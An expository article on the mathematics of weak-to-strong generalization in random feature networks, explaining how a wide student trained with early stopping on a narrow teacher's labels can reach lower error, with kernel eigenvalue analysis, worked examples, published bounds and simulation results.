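# Random feature models of a small teacher and a large student

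## A small teacher, a large student and the random feature model

A random feature network is a neural network with two layers of weights. The bottom weights are drawn at random and kept fixed, and only the top weights are trained on data. Such networks date back to the 2000s, when they were used as a substitute for kernel methods, a family of accurate but slow learning algorithms. Theorists later used them as a simplified model of neural networks in general, because the training problem is simple enough to solve exactly.

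More recently, theorists have also used random feature models to study teaching. A small network, the teacher, trains on the true answers to some problem and then labels a large supply of new inputs. A much wider network, the student, trains only on those labels. The student sometimes ends up more accurate than the teacher, although one would expect it to copy the teacher's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) named this outcome weak-to-strong generalization in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where they reported it in large language models trained on the labels of smaller ones.

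When a large pretrained student outperforms a small teacher, the reason is hard to identify because the student has many possible advantages. It might search longer for an answer, or it might already know the subject from pretraining, like a Chinese speaker who learns the names of Chinese colleagues from a teacher who speaks no Chinese. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), who give this example in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, asked whether a student can still beat its teacher when its only advantage is size. Random feature networks suit this question because neither network is pretrained and both draw their hidden units from the same distribution. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, add that a model's strength here unambiguously means its width, the number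 of hidden units.

### How to measure the gain

The target $f^*$ is the function that assigns the true answer, a number, to every input $x$. The error of a network $f$ is the mean squared error, the average of $(f(x)-f^*(x))^2$ over random inputs. The average of $f^*(x)^2$ is always 1 here, so a network that always predicts zero has error 1. The teacher's error is $L_{\mathrm{TE}}$ and the student's is $L_{\mathrm{ST}}$. Both are errors against the true target, even though the student does not train on the target's values.

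Burns and colleagues proposed a score for the gain, the performance gap recovered (PGR). It compares the student with the same model trained on true labels, whose error is the "ceiling":

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{L_{\mathrm{TE}}-L_{\mathrm{ST}}}{L_{\mathrm{TE}}-L_{\mathrm{ceiling}}}\;\ge\;\frac{L_{\mathrm{TE}}-L_{\mathrm{ST}}}{L_{\mathrm{TE}}}.$$

The original definition uses accuracy instead of error, but the signs cancel. The inequality holds whenever the student is at least as good as the teacher. Suppose the teacher has error 0.20, the student has error 0.05, and a student trained on true labels would have error 0.02, which is the ceiling. Then the PGR is 0.15/0.18, or about 0.83. The right-hand side gives 0.75 without using the ceiling, so Medvedev and colleagues work with it and never compute the ceiling.

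They also point out that PGR is a coarse measure when errors are small. If the teacher's error $L_{\mathrm{TE}}$ is 0.01, a student with error $L_{\mathrm{TE}}^{1.5}$ has error 0.001, and one with error $L_{\mathrm{TE}}^{2}$ has error 0.0001. Their PGRs are at least 0.90 and 0.99, both close to the maximum of 1, although the first student's error is ten times the second's. Most of the theory is therefore about the exponent that relates the student's error to the teacher's.

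Since the bottom weights are random, a different draw gives a different teacher, and so a different student. The squared bias is the squared distance between the target and the average prediction over all draws, and the variance is the mean squared distance of a single network's predictions from that average. The two add up to the expected error. A ridge penalty is a term proportional to the sum of the squared weights, added to the training error so that the best fit has smaller weights and the fitted function lies closer to zero. Gradient descent lowers the training error by many small changes to the weights, each in the direction of steepest decrease. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, where the weights follow a smooth path in time described by a differential equation. Early stopping means ending training before the network fully fits its labels.

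### A nonlinear function with a linear training problem

The network computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, s(u_i\cdot x).$$

The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. Each of the $m$ hidden units has a vector $u_i$ of bottom weights and a top weight $w_i$. Unit $i$ takes the dot product of $u_i$ and $x$, applies a fixed activation function $s$, and multiplies the result by $w_i$. The network's output is the sum of these $m$ values. Some authors divide the sum by $\sqrt m$, which only changes the scale of the top weights.

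With the $u_i$ frozen, the value of each random feature $g_i(x) = s(u_i\cdot x)$ is known for every input before training starts. The prediction is a weighted sum of these $m$ features, so training amounts to ordinary linear regression on them. Montanari and Saeed, in *Universality of empirical risk minimization* (2022), describe the network as a linear model in its top weights. The function can still be as nonlinear in $x$ as $s$ allows.

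What this buys is a squared error that is a quadratic function of the top weights, a bowl without false bottoms. To find the lowest point one sets the slope to zero and gets $m$ linear equations,

$$\sum_{j} \mathbb{E}[g_i g_j]\, w_j=\mathbb{E}[g_i f^*],\qquad i=1,\dots,m,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. If the $u_i$ could move as well, they would sit inside $s$, the equations would no longer be linear, and the columns of the regression would change while it ran.

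### From shortcut to model

*Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) made the idea widely known. A kernel is a function $K(x,x')$ that measures how similar two inputs are. A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of the similarities between a new input and the training examples. Training it requires, in principle, a table of the similarities between all pairs of training examples. Training a support vector machine, the standard method of the time, on half a million examples could take days on a powerful workstation.

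Rahimi and Recht observed that many popular kernels are averages over random functions. For the Gaussian kernel, one draws a random vector $\omega$ from a suitable distribution and a random shift $b$, then computes $\sqrt2\cos(\omega\cdot x+b)$ for both inputs. The product of the two values equals the kernel on average. Averaging over a few hundred draws already gives a close approximation. For a fixed pair of inputs, the probability of an error larger than a given size falls exponentially in the number of draws. One can then run ridge regression on these random features, without a table of kernel values for all pairs of inputs.

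On a data set of 522,000 forest plots, an exact support vector machine took 44 hours and misclassified 2.2% of the test cases. Ridge regression on random features that record an input's cell in a randomly shifted grid had the same error rate and took 25 minutes. With cosine features, it took 71 minutes and misclassified 11.6%, so the type of feature mattered a lot. On a smaller census task, the cosine features had 5% error and took 36 seconds, while the exact method had 9% error and took 13 minutes.

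A cosine of a random projection is a hidden unit with frozen first-layer weights, and later theory treated the model as a neural network made of such units. *Minimum complexity interpolation in random features models* (2021) describes the model both as an approximate kernel and as a two-layer network with random first-layer weights. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (2020) gives two reasons to prefer this model to plain linear regression as a toy neural network. The number of parameters can vary independently of the number of inputs, and the random first layer mimics the random starting weights of a real network.

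Rahimi and Recht used $m$ random features to approximate the full kernel, and the unwanted error was tolerable because it shrank quickly as $m$ grew. The study of teachers and students instead makes use of this error, which is the only source of the teacher's weakness. The student is the (nearly) exact kernel method that the teacher approximates badly.

A network with a frozen bottom layer cannot form new features from data, an ability that practitioners consider central to deep learning. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features* (2024), the first layer takes a single large gradient step before its weights are frozen, and even this is enough to make its features behave like random ones with a few strong extra directions that come from the data. Oh, Song and Yun, in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), study weak-to-strong generalization in the reverse arrangement,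 where the student's first layer learns and its second layer is fixed. Before a random feature network receives any labels, by contrast, the distribution of the $u_i$ already determines which functions the network can build and the order in which it learns them.

The neural tangent model is an intermediate case that replaces a network with its linear approximation around the starting weights. Some very wide trained networks stay close to this approximation, so linear models of this type are more than a convenience. But the tangent model has many features per hidden unit, all dependent on the same random vector, whereas a random feature network has one independent feature per unit. In *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023), Misiakiewicz and Montanari attribute the random feature model's much easier analysis to this independence.

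### The kernel and its eigendirections

Treating functions as vectors in a high-dimensional space helps show what a random feature network learns easily and what it learns slowly. The overlap of two functions is the average of their product over random inputs, $\langle f,g\rangle=\mathbb{E}[f(x)g(x)]$. The squared length of a function is its overlap with itself, and two functions are orthogonal if their overlap is zero. The error of a network is the squared distance between its function and the target function.

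The kernel of the network is the average product of a random unit's outputs at two inputs:

$$K(x,x')=\mathbb{E}_u\big[s(u\cdot x)\,s(u\cdot x')\big].$$

$K(x, x')$ is large when units that respond strongly to $x$ also tend to respond strongly to $x'$. A network with $m$ units has its own version of $K$, an average over those units, which approaches $K$ as $m$ grows.

A kernel behaves like a symmetric matrix with one row and one column per input, and like a matrix it has eigenvectors. An eigendirection is a function $e$ that keeps its shape when one averages it against the kernel:

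$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[K(x,y)\,e(y)\big]=\lambda\, e(x).$$

The number $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. We can choose the eigendirections $e_1,e_2,\dots$ to be orthogonal and of length 1, and then $K(x,x')=\sum_k\lambda_k e_k(x)e_k(x')$. Every function the network can approximate is a weighted sum of eigendirections.

The theory needs two meanings of $\lambda_k$. It is the kernel's eigenvalue for $e_k$, and it is also the average squared overlap between $e_k$ and a random unit $g(x)=s(u\cdot x)$. These are equal because the squared overlap contains two copies of $g$, and averaging their product over $u$ gives the kernel. The eigenvalue therefore measures how strongly a typical hidden unit points along $e_k$. A small network has only a few typical units, and these contain little of the directions with tiny eigenvalues, so it has limited ability to build functions from those directions.

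The other meaning concerns speed. Under gradient flow each top weight changes in proportion to the overlap of its unit with the current misfit, the difference between the network's output and its labels. Add up what these changes do to the output at $x$, and the units combine into the kernel again. In a very wide network the output $f_t$ at time $t$ obeys

$$\frac{d}{dt}f_t(x)=-\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[K(x,y)\,\big(f_t(y)-\text{label}(y)\big)\big].$$

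Along the eigendirection $e_k$, the equation becomes $da_k/dt=-\lambda_k(a_k-b_k)$, where $a_k$ is the network's coefficient and $b_k$ is that of the labels. Each $a_k$ approaches $b_k$ independently of the other directions, on a time scale of $1/\lambda_k$. The bottom weights enter only through $K$, so the particular random draw of those weights does not affect an infinitely wide network.

### Two standard versions

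The first standard version uses the ReLU activation, $s(z)=\max(z,0)$, with both the inputs and the bottom weights uniform on the sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. Rotating the sphere does not change the distribution of the $u_i$, so $K(x,x')$ depends only on the angle between the two inputs. The eigendirections of every kernel with that symmetry are the spherical harmonics. On a circle, these are the sines and cosines of Fourier analysis. In higher dimensions, they are polynomials grouped by degree: degree 0 is the constant, degree 1 contains the coordinates $x_1,\dots,x_d$, degree 2 contains functions like $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2-x_2^2$, and so on. All harmonics of the same degree have the same eigenvalue.

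Their number at degree $k\ge1$ is

$$N_k=\frac{(2k+d-2)\,(k+d-3)!}{k!\,(d-2)!},$$

which grows like $d^k$ for fixed $k$. The eigenvalue shrinks like $d^{-(k+1)}$. Each step up in degree thus brings about $d$ times as many directions and makes each of them about $d$ times weaker. The eigenvalues of all directions together sum to the average squared length of a unit, $1/(2d)$, as Oliveira and Paquette calculate. (An appendix of Medvedev and colleagues has 1 for this sum. The number serves there as an upper bound, so the slip does no harm.)

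Odd degrees above 1 have eigenvalue zero because the ReLU function equals $\tfrac12 z+\tfrac12|z|$. The linear term contributes only to degree 1, and $|z|$ takes the same value at $z$ and $-z$, so it contributes only to even degrees. No ReLU network of this form, however wide, can represent a function like $x_1x_2x_3$, so the targets in the theory are sums of a linear function and even polynomials. Other activations leave out other degrees. For example, tanh keeps only the odd ones.

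The formulas give the following values for $d=32$, the dimension in the main ReLU simulation of Medvedev and colleagues.

| Degree | Example | Eigendirections | Eigenvalue of each | Share of a unit's squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | constant | 1 | $5.1\times10^{-3}$ | 32% |
| 1 | $x_1$ | 32 | $2.4\times10^{-4}$ | 50% |
| 2 | $x_1x_2$ | 527 | $4.6\times10^{-6}$ | 16% |
| 3 | $x_1x_2x_3$ | 5,952 | 0 | 0 |
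| 4 | $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 51,832 | $3.8\times10^{-9}$ | 1.3% |

A wide network in this setting learns the linear part of its labels on a time scale of about 4,000 units and takes over 50 times as long to learn the quadratic part. The teachers in that simulation had between 16 and 256 hidden units, far too few to cover the 527 directions of degree 2.

In the second standard version, the activation is $s(z)=z$, the bottom weights are standard Gaussian, and the inputs are Gaussian with independent coordinates of unequal variance, $\psi_1\ge\psi_2\ge\dots\ge\psi_d$. The network then computes $\beta\cdot x$ with $\beta=\sum_i w_iu_i$, a linear function of the input. Unlike plain linear regression, a network with fewer units than inputs can only reach those $\beta$ in the random $m$-dimensional subspace that its $u_i$ span. The kernel is $K(x,x')=x\cdot x'$. Its eigendirections are the coordinates,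 rescaled to length 1, and the eigenvalue of coordinate $i$ is its variance $\psi_i$. The unequal variances can be read as the effect of earlier fixed layers that stretched the data in some directions and squeezed it in others.

In the linear version, the theorist can choose any $\psi_i$. The randomness is also simpler, because a unit's coefficients along the eigendirections are independent Gaussian numbers. A ReLU unit's coefficients are uncorrelated but neither Gaussian nor independent, so several ReLU results require an extra assumption called Gaussian universality, which is that replacing the features with Gaussian variables of equal covariance leaves the errors unchanged.

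### Training in two stages

Medvedev and colleagues set up the experiment as follows, and Oliveira and Paquette adopt the same procedure.

The teacher has $M_{\mathrm{TE}}$ random units and trains first, on the true target with unlimited data. This means that its top weights minimize the error over the whole input distribution. There is no label noise or sampling error, so its remaining error comes from having too few units.

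The student then draws its own $M_{\mathrm{ST}}$ bottom weights from the same distribution, where $M_{\mathrm{ST}}$ is much larger than $M_{\mathrm{TE}}$. Its top weights all start at zero, so it initially predicts zero everywhere. It trains by gradient descent on fresh inputs labeled with the teacher's predictions. These inputs are also unlimited, so the steps can be arbitrarily small, and the analysis replaces them with gradient flow up to some stopping time $T$. Most theorems assume an infinitely wide student. Medvedev and colleagues state that their infinite-width results extend to students of large enough finite width, and their ReLU simulations used 16,384 units.

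The setup is favorable to both networks, and the student's only advantage over the teacher is its width, which gives it more features but not better ones. This also makes the puzzle sharper, because a student this wide can represent the teacher's function arbitrarily closely and trains only on that function. A perfectly trained student would therefore have exactly the teacher's error.

### The teacher as a projection

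The functions the teacher can compute are the weighted sums of its units $g_1,\dots,g_m$, which form a linear subspace of the space of all functions. Training minimizes squared error, so it finds the function in this subspace closest to the target $f^*$. The trained teacher $f_T$ is therefore the orthogonal projection of $f^*$ onto the span of its features.

Two equalities follow that much of the later theory uses. The leftover $f^*-f_T$ is perpendicular to everything in the subspace, including $f_T$ itself. Hence $\langle f_T,f^*-f_T\rangle=0$, or

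$$\langle f_T,f^*\rangle=\|f_T\|^2 .$$

The target, the teacher and the leftover also form a right-angled triangle with the target as its longest side. The target has length 1 and the squared length of the leftover is the teacher's error, so Pythagoras gives $1=\|f_T\|^2+L_{\mathrm{TE}}$. Together:

$$\|f_T\|^2=\langle f_T,f^*\rangle=1-L_{\mathrm{TE}} .$$

The teacher's squared length and its overlap with the target are the same number, and the error alone determines it. (A ridge penalty or a finite sample would in general spoil both equalities, because the teacher would no longer be an exact projection.)

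The teacher's function is the sum of a multiple of the target and a part orthogonal to the target. The multiple is the overlap, $1-L_{\mathrm{TE}}$, so the teacher undershoots the target by a fraction $L_{\mathrm{TE}}$, which contributes $L_{\mathrm{TE}}^2$ to the squared error. The rest of the error, $L_{\mathrm{TE}}(1-L_{\mathrm{TE}})$, comes from the orthogonal part, which the teacher includes only because its few units contain it. For an accurate teacher, nearly all of the error comes from the orthogonal part.

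The smallest possible example is a linear network with two inputs and one hidden unit. Let $x_1$ have variance 1 and $x_2$ variance 0.25, let the target be $x_1$, and suppose the random draw gave $u=(1,1)$. The teacher can only represent multiples of $x_1+x_2$. The best multiple is 0.8, so the teacher labels every input with $0.8x_1+0.8x_2$. This function has squared length $0.64+0.64\times0.25=0.8$, overlap 0.8 with the target, and error 0.2. The error is the sum of 0.04 from the coefficient of $x_1$, which is 0.8 instead of 1, and 0.16 from the spurious $x_2$ term.

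The draw $u=(1,-1)$ was just as likely and would have produced the teacher $0.8x_1-0.8x_2$, with the same error. Averaging the two teachers cancels the spurious $x_2$ terms and leaves $0.8x_1$. In this pair, the undershoot is the bias and the spurious term is the variance. A student learns from only one of the two teachers, so it cannot average the spurious term away. But the eigenvalue along $x_2$ is a quarter of the one along $x_1$, so a wide student learns the spurious term four times more slowly than the $x_1$ term.

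## How early stopping lets the student surpass the teacher

The student that trains on the labels $0.8x_1+0.8x_2$ starts at zero and learns the two terms at different speeds. The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.25, so at time $t$ its coefficient of $x_1$ is $0.8(1-e^{-t})$ and its coefficient of $x_2$ is $0.8(1-e^{-t/4})$. At $t=3$ the student computes about $0.76x_1+0.42x_2$, so it has learned most of the useful term but only about half of the spurious one. Its error against the true target $x_1$ is $0.24^2+0.25\times0.42^2$, or about 0.10, which is half the teacher's error of 0.20. With further training, the $x_2$ coefficient approaches 0.8 and the error rises to 0.20.

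The same thing happens in larger networks, where the gain can be far greater than a factor of two. The size of the gain depends on how much more slowly the student learns the teacher's mistakes than it learns the target.

### The student's path

Under gradient flow, the coefficient $a_k$ of a very wide student along the eigendirection $e_k$ obeys $da_k/dt=-\lambda_k(a_k-b_k)$, where $b_k$ is now the teacher's coefficient. The solution that starts at zero is $a_k(t)=(1-e^{-\lambda_k t})\,b_k$. (Its derivative is $\lambda_k e^{-\lambda_k t}b_k$, which equals $\lambda_k(b_k-a_k)$, as required.) The student's output after time $t$ is therefore

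$$f_t(x)=\sum_k\big(1-e^{-\lambda_k t}\big)\,b_k\,e_k(x).$$

After training for time $t$, the student has learned a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda_k t}$ of the teacher's component in each eigendirection. This fraction is 63% at $t=1/\lambda_k$ and over 99% at $t=5/\lambda_k$. When $t$ is much smaller than $1/\lambda_k$, the fraction is close to $\lambda_k t$, so the student has learned very little in directions with tiny eigenvalues. Oliveira and Paquette describe early stopping in this model as a spectral cutoff, because the student copies the teacher in directions with eigenvalues above a certain value and stays near zero in the rest.

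If $c_k$ is the target's coefficient along $e_k$, the student's error is

$$L_{\mathrm{ST}}(t)=\sum_k\Big(\big(1-e^{-\lambda_k t}\big)b_k-c_k\Big)^2 .$$

In a direction where the target has no component, $c_k$ is zero and the term can only grow with time. Where the target has a component, the term shrinks as the student approaches it. Early stopping helps if the eigenvalues are much larger in directions where the target has a component than in directions where it has none.

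Unequal speeds are essential here. Suppose all eigenvalues were the same. The student would then be a scaled-down copy $q f_T$ of the teacher at every moment, with $q$ rising from 0 to 1. The teacher is a projection of the target, so its squared length and its overlap with the target both equal $1-L_{\mathrm{TE}}$, and the student's error works out to

$$\|q f_T-f^*\|^2=1-(2q-q^2)(1-L_{\mathrm{TE}}).$$

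This error falls as $q$ rises to 1, where it equals the teacher's error. Shrinking the teacher's function uniformly therefore increases the error, and the student can beat the teacher only by shrinking some directions more than others.

### Why the student learns the teacher's mistakes late

Most of a typical hidden unit is unrelated to the target. Training combines the teacher's units so that their useful parts add up and the rest cancels as far as possible. With few units, the cancellation is poor and leaves a random mixture of the unrelated parts.

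This mixture lies mainly in directions with small eigenvalues. There are few directions with large eigenvalues, and every unit has a large component along them, so a modest number of units can get those coefficients right. Directions with small eigenvalues can far outnumber the teacher's units. When they do, no choice of top weights sets all of their coefficients to zero while keeping the useful part.

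For a ReLU teacher with 256 units and a linear target in 32 dimensions, most of the spurious content in the teacher's output is quadratic. A wide student learns the quadratic part long after the linear part.

### A worked example

Suppose the units are linear and the inputs have one coordinate of variance 1 and 1,000,000 coordinates of variance 0.0001. The target is the coordinate with variance 1. The other coordinates have a total variance of 100, so on average only about 1% of a unit's squared length lies along the target.

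Suppose each of the teacher's 10,000 units gets a top weight equal to its coefficient along the target, divided by 10,000. The useful parts then add up to about 1. The spurious parts of different units are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to $10{,}000\times100/10{,}000^2=0.01$. The best weights do slightly better, with a teacher error of 0.0098 according to the random matrix formula.

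The teacher's function is then $1-0.0098=0.9902$ times the target plus a spurious part with squared length $0.0098\times0.9902=0.0097$. This squared length is spread over a million directions, which leaves about 0.00000001 per direction. The spurious part still makes up 99% of the teacher's error, since the shortfall in the target's coefficient contributes only $0.0098^2=0.000096$.

All the spurious directions that matter share the eigenvalue 0.0001, so one factor describes how much of them the student has learned, and how the teacher's mistakes divide among them makes no difference:

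$$L_{\mathrm{ST}}(t)=\big(1-0.9902\,(1-e^{-t})\big)^2+0.0097\,\big(1-e^{-0.0001t}\big)^2 .$$

At $t=1$ the student has learned 63.2% of the teacher's useful component, or $0.632\times0.9902=0.626$ of the target. It lacks the remaining 0.374, whose square is 0.14. The spurious term is negligible because the student has learned only one ten-thousandth of each spurious coefficient.

At $t=10$ the factor $1-e^{-10}$ is 0.99995. The student lacks about 0.00985 of the target, which adds 0.000097 to the error. It has 0.1% of each spurious coefficient, and because the error scales with the square of that fraction, these coefficients add only a millionth of the 0.0097.

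At $t=10{,}000$ the spurious directions reach the stage that the useful direction reached at $t=1$. The student has learned 63.2% of each spurious coefficient, so they contribute $0.632^2\times0.0097=0.0039$ to the error. Adding the error from the undershoot gives 0.0040.

| Time | Share of useful component learned | Error from missing target | Share of spurious part learned | Error from spurious part | Student error |
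|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 0.14 | 0.01% | $10^{-10}$ | 0.14 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000097 | 0.1% | $10^{-8}$ | 0.000097 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.000096 | 1.0% | $10^{-6}$ | 0.000097 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.000096 | 9.5% | 0.000088 | 0.00018 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0.000096 | 63.2% | 0.0039 | 0.0040 |
| no stop | 100% | 0.000096 | 100% | 0.0097 | 0.0098 |

At the best stopping time, the student has about a hundredth of the teacher's error, which is a PGR of at least 0.99. The stopping time does not have to be exact. The student's error falls below the teacher's at about $t=2.4$ and stays below it at every finite time after that. Between about $t=5.5$ and $t=1{,}050$, the student's error is within a factor of two of its minimum.

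The remaining error is essentially the undershoot. The labels contain 0.9902 of the target, and further training on them does not add the missing 0.0098.

The teacher would not get the same benefit from stopping early, because it already has the lowest error of any function that its 10,000 units can form. At $t=10$ the student's function is almost exactly a multiple of the first coordinate, which the teacher's units cannot produce without the spurious terms. The student's width lets it represent the teacher's function with these terms largely removed, and its kernel determines which parts are removed.

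The kernel helps only because the target lies where learning is fast. If the target were one of the million small coordinates, the same teacher would have an error of about 0.99. Nearly all of its function, both useful and spurious, would lie in coordinates that share one eigenvalue, so early stopping would scale the teacher down almost uniformly and the student would gain almost nothing.

### A bound from feature alignment

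In the worked example, the target occupies a single direction and all other eigenvalues are equal. We can drop both conditions by dividing the eigendirections into a fast group, which contains the whole target, and a slow group, whose eigenvalues are at most $\lambda_{\mathrm{slow}}$. Let $\lambda_*$ be the smallest eigenvalue among the directions in which the target has a component. If an infinitely wide student stops training at time $T$, its error has three sources.

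The student may not have finished learning the target by time $T$. The unlearned fraction is at most $e^{-\lambda_*T}$ along every target direction, and the total error this causes is also at most $e^{-\lambda_*T}$.

The student may have started to copy the teacher's mistakes in the slow group, but it has copied at most a fraction $\lambda_{\mathrm{slow}}T$ of each. The combined squared length of these mistakes is at most $L_{\mathrm{TE}}$, so the copied parts add at most $(\lambda_{\mathrm{slow}}T)^2L_{\mathrm{TE}}$ to the student's error.

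Early stopping does not remove the teacher's mistakes within the fast group. These mistakes are small if the teacher's units can nearly reproduce the fast directions. Each function of length 1 made of fast directions has a squared distance to the closest function the teacher can form, and $\kappa$ is the largest of these squared distances. When $\kappa$ is 0, the teacher can represent the whole fast group, and when it is 1, there is some fast function that the teacher cannot even partly reproduce. This measure is a simple version of the teacher-student feature alignment on which Medvedev and colleagues base their general bound.

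The teacher's mistake $f_T-f^*$ is perpendicular to every function the teacher can form. Split a fast function $e$ into a part the teacher can form and a remainder $r$, with $\|r\|^2\le\kappa$. The first part has no overlap with the mistake, so

$$\langle f_T-f^*,e\rangle^2=\langle f_T-f^*,r\rangle^2\le\kappa\,L_{\mathrm{TE}} .$$

This holds for every fast $e$ of length 1, including the one that points along the fast part of the mistake, so the squared length of that whole part is at most $\kappa L_{\mathrm{TE}}$. Together,

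$$L_{\mathrm{ST}}(T)\;\le\;\kappa\,L_{\mathrm{TE}}+(\lambda_{\mathrm{slow}}T)^2L_{\mathrm{TE}}+e^{-\lambda_*T}.$$

In the worked example, the target is the only fast direction. Its squared distance from the teacher's functions is by definition the teacher's error, so $\kappa=L_{\mathrm{TE}}$ and the first term is $L_{\mathrm{TE}}^2$. At $T=15$ the three terms are $9.6\times10^{-5}$, $2\times10^{-8}$ and $3\times10^{-7}$, so the bound is nearly exact.

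The bound also shows why the eigenvalues need a gap. $T$ must be several times longer than $1/\lambda_*$ to make the last term small, but much shorter than $1/\lambda_{\mathrm{slow}}$ to keep the middle term small. Suppose the teacher's error is 0.01 and we want the student's error to be on the order of 0.0001. Then $e^{-\lambda_*T}$ has to fall to 0.0001, which takes $T=9.2/\lambda_*$, and $\lambda_{\mathrm{slow}}T$ must not exceed 0.1. So $\lambda_*$ must be at least about 90 times $\lambda_{\mathrm{slow}}$. The ratio was 10,000 in the worked example but only 4 in the example with two inputs, where early stopping halved the error.

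The gap between the fast and slow groups can also lie further below the target, so that the fast group includes directions the target does not use. This shrinks the middle term, because the slow eigenvalues are smaller, but it increases $\kappa$, because the teacher must represent more directions, including weaker ones.

### The guarantee for ReLU networks

For ReLU units on the sphere, the natural place for the boundary is between two degrees of spherical harmonics. Suppose the target has degree $k$, the teacher has $m$ units, and the fast group consists of all degrees up to some $s\ge k$. The alignment term in the bound of Medvedev and colleagues, as Oliveira and Paquette restate it, is

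$$\frac{4\,\Lambda_{\le s}\,\Lambda_{>s}\,\log^2 m}{\lambda_s^2\,m}\;L_{\mathrm{TE}},$$

where $\lambda_s$ is the eigenvalue at degree $s$, and $\Lambda_{\le s}$ and $\Lambda_{>s}$ are the sums of all eigenvalues up to and above that degree. The bound can fail for an unlucky draw of the teacher's units, but the probability of failure is at most $2/m+N_ke^{-cm/N_k}$, where $N_k$ is the number of harmonics of degree $k$ and $c$ is a constant.

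The eigenvalue sums are of order $1/d$ and $\lambda_s$ is of order $d^{-(s+1)}$, so the factor in front of $L_{\mathrm{TE}}$ is about $d^{2s}/m$, up to logarithmic factors. Even with the lowest possible boundary, $s=k$, the bound guarantees a gain only if the teacher has more than about $d^{2k}$ units.

This is the source of the width condition in the main ReLU theorem of Medvedev and colleagues. The theorem covers targets that are even polynomials of degree $k$ and teachers with a width of order $d^{2k}$ or more. Under Gaussian universality, a student that stops at a suitable time has an error of order

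$$L_{\mathrm{ST}}\approx L_{\mathrm{TE}}^{1.49}$$

or lower.

The exponent comes from moving the boundary as the teacher grows. With the dimension and target fixed, the alignment factor scales roughly as $1/(\lambda_s^2m)$, and the factor for the slow directions scales roughly as the square of the next eigenvalue after $\lambda_s$. At high degrees neighboring eigenvalues are close together, so both factors can be treated as functions of one number $\lambda$. They are equal when $\lambda$ is about $m^{-1/4}$, and each is then about $m^{-1/2}$. The teacher's error is about $1/m$, so the student's is at most about $m^{-3/2}$, or $L_{\mathrm{TE}}^{1.5}$. Lowering the exponent from 1.5 to 1.49 absorbs the logarithmic factors.

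The argument assumes Gaussian universality only in its last step, which writes $m^{-1/2}$ as a power of the teacher's error. Oliveira and Paquette point out that the underlying bound holds for the actual random units without this assumption. But the last step requires knowing that the teacher's error is not much smaller than $1/m$. Otherwise, the student's error could be tiny and still not be small relative to the teacher's.

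The exponent 1.49 reflects the method of proof more than the behavior of the networks. At particular widths the same bound gives an exponent as high as 5/3. For a linear target and a teacher with $d^4$ units, for instance, the alignment factor and the slow-direction factor are both of order $d^{-2}$ and the teacher's error is of order $d^{-3}$, so the student's error is at most of order $d^{-5}$. The bound is loose mainly because of how it estimates the alignment. The averaging argument from the worked example suggests that a teacher misses a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda_s$ by about $\Lambda_{>s}/(\lambda_sm)$, or $d^s/m$, whereas the bound uses $d^{2s}/m$. Oliveira and Paquette's sharper calculation, which does rely on Gaussian universality, raises the exponent to 2 for targets of a single degree.

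### Linear units and the constant

For linear units, Medvedev and colleagues prove an exponent of 2 directly. The target can lie in high-variance coordinates while the rest of the variance is spread thinly over many others. If the gap between the high and low variances is wide enough, the last two terms of the bound are negligible. The remaining alignment term is of order $L_{\mathrm{TE}}^2$ when the target's directions are about as hard for the teacher to represent as the target itself.

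An exponent describes what happens as the teacher's error goes to zero, but it does not show whether a teacher with an error of 5% has a better student. A second version of the theorem covers teachers whose error stays fixed, but its bound has a constant of 100. Since $100\,L_{\mathrm{TE}}^2$ is smaller than $L_{\mathrm{TE}}$ only when $L_{\mathrm{TE}}$ is below 0.01, this version guarantees a gain only for teachers that are already that accurate. The teacher in the worked example is barely below this threshold, and a bound of this form would guarantee only that its student's error is at most 0.0096, about a hundred times the error the student actually reaches.

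So the guarantee doesn't apply to a moderately accurate teacher, even though the formula for the student's path often predicts a gain. The teacher with two inputs had an error of 0.20, twenty times the threshold, and early stopping still halved it.

### Simulations

Medvedev and colleagues also trained students in simulation and fitted a power law relating the student's error to the teacher's. In the ReLU experiment, the teachers had 16 to 256 units, the student was 64 to 1,024 times as wide as its teacher, and the fitted exponent was 1.85. With that exponent, a tenfold drop in the teacher's error corresponds to a 71-fold drop in the student's, compared with 31-fold for the guaranteed exponent of 1.49.

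These teachers were narrower than the theorem requires. In 32 dimensions, $d^{2k}$ is 1,024 for a linear target and about a million for a quadratic one. The comparison is rough because the theorem specifies the width only up to a constant factor, but it suggests that the gain appears at widths well below those the proof covers. The simulation cannot establish the limiting exponent, because the widths span only a factor of 16 and the gap between the linear and quadratic eigenvalues is only about 50.

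With linear units, the fitted exponent was 2.03, which agrees with the theorem. The lower bound on the student's error rules out exponents above 2 only in the limit of small errors, so a fitted value slightly above 2 is compatible with it.

### Training with a logistic loss

The calculation so far depends on squared error. Classifiers are usually trained with the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-yf(x)})$, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the sign of $f(x)$ is the predicted class. The gradient of this loss with respect to the output $f(x)$ has magnitude $1/(1+e^{yf(x)})$, which is close to zero when the network classifies the example correctly by a wide margin. This gradient is not linear in the output, so the eigendirections affect one another and the formula $1-e^{-\lambda_kt}$ does not apply.

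The beginning of training is still easy to calculate. The student's output starts at zero, so every example pulls it toward its label with strength ½. If the inputs are Gaussian and the labels are the signs of the teacher's output, then after a small first step the student's coefficient on each coordinate is proportional to the teacher's coefficient times that coordinate's variance, so the student again learns high-variance directions first.

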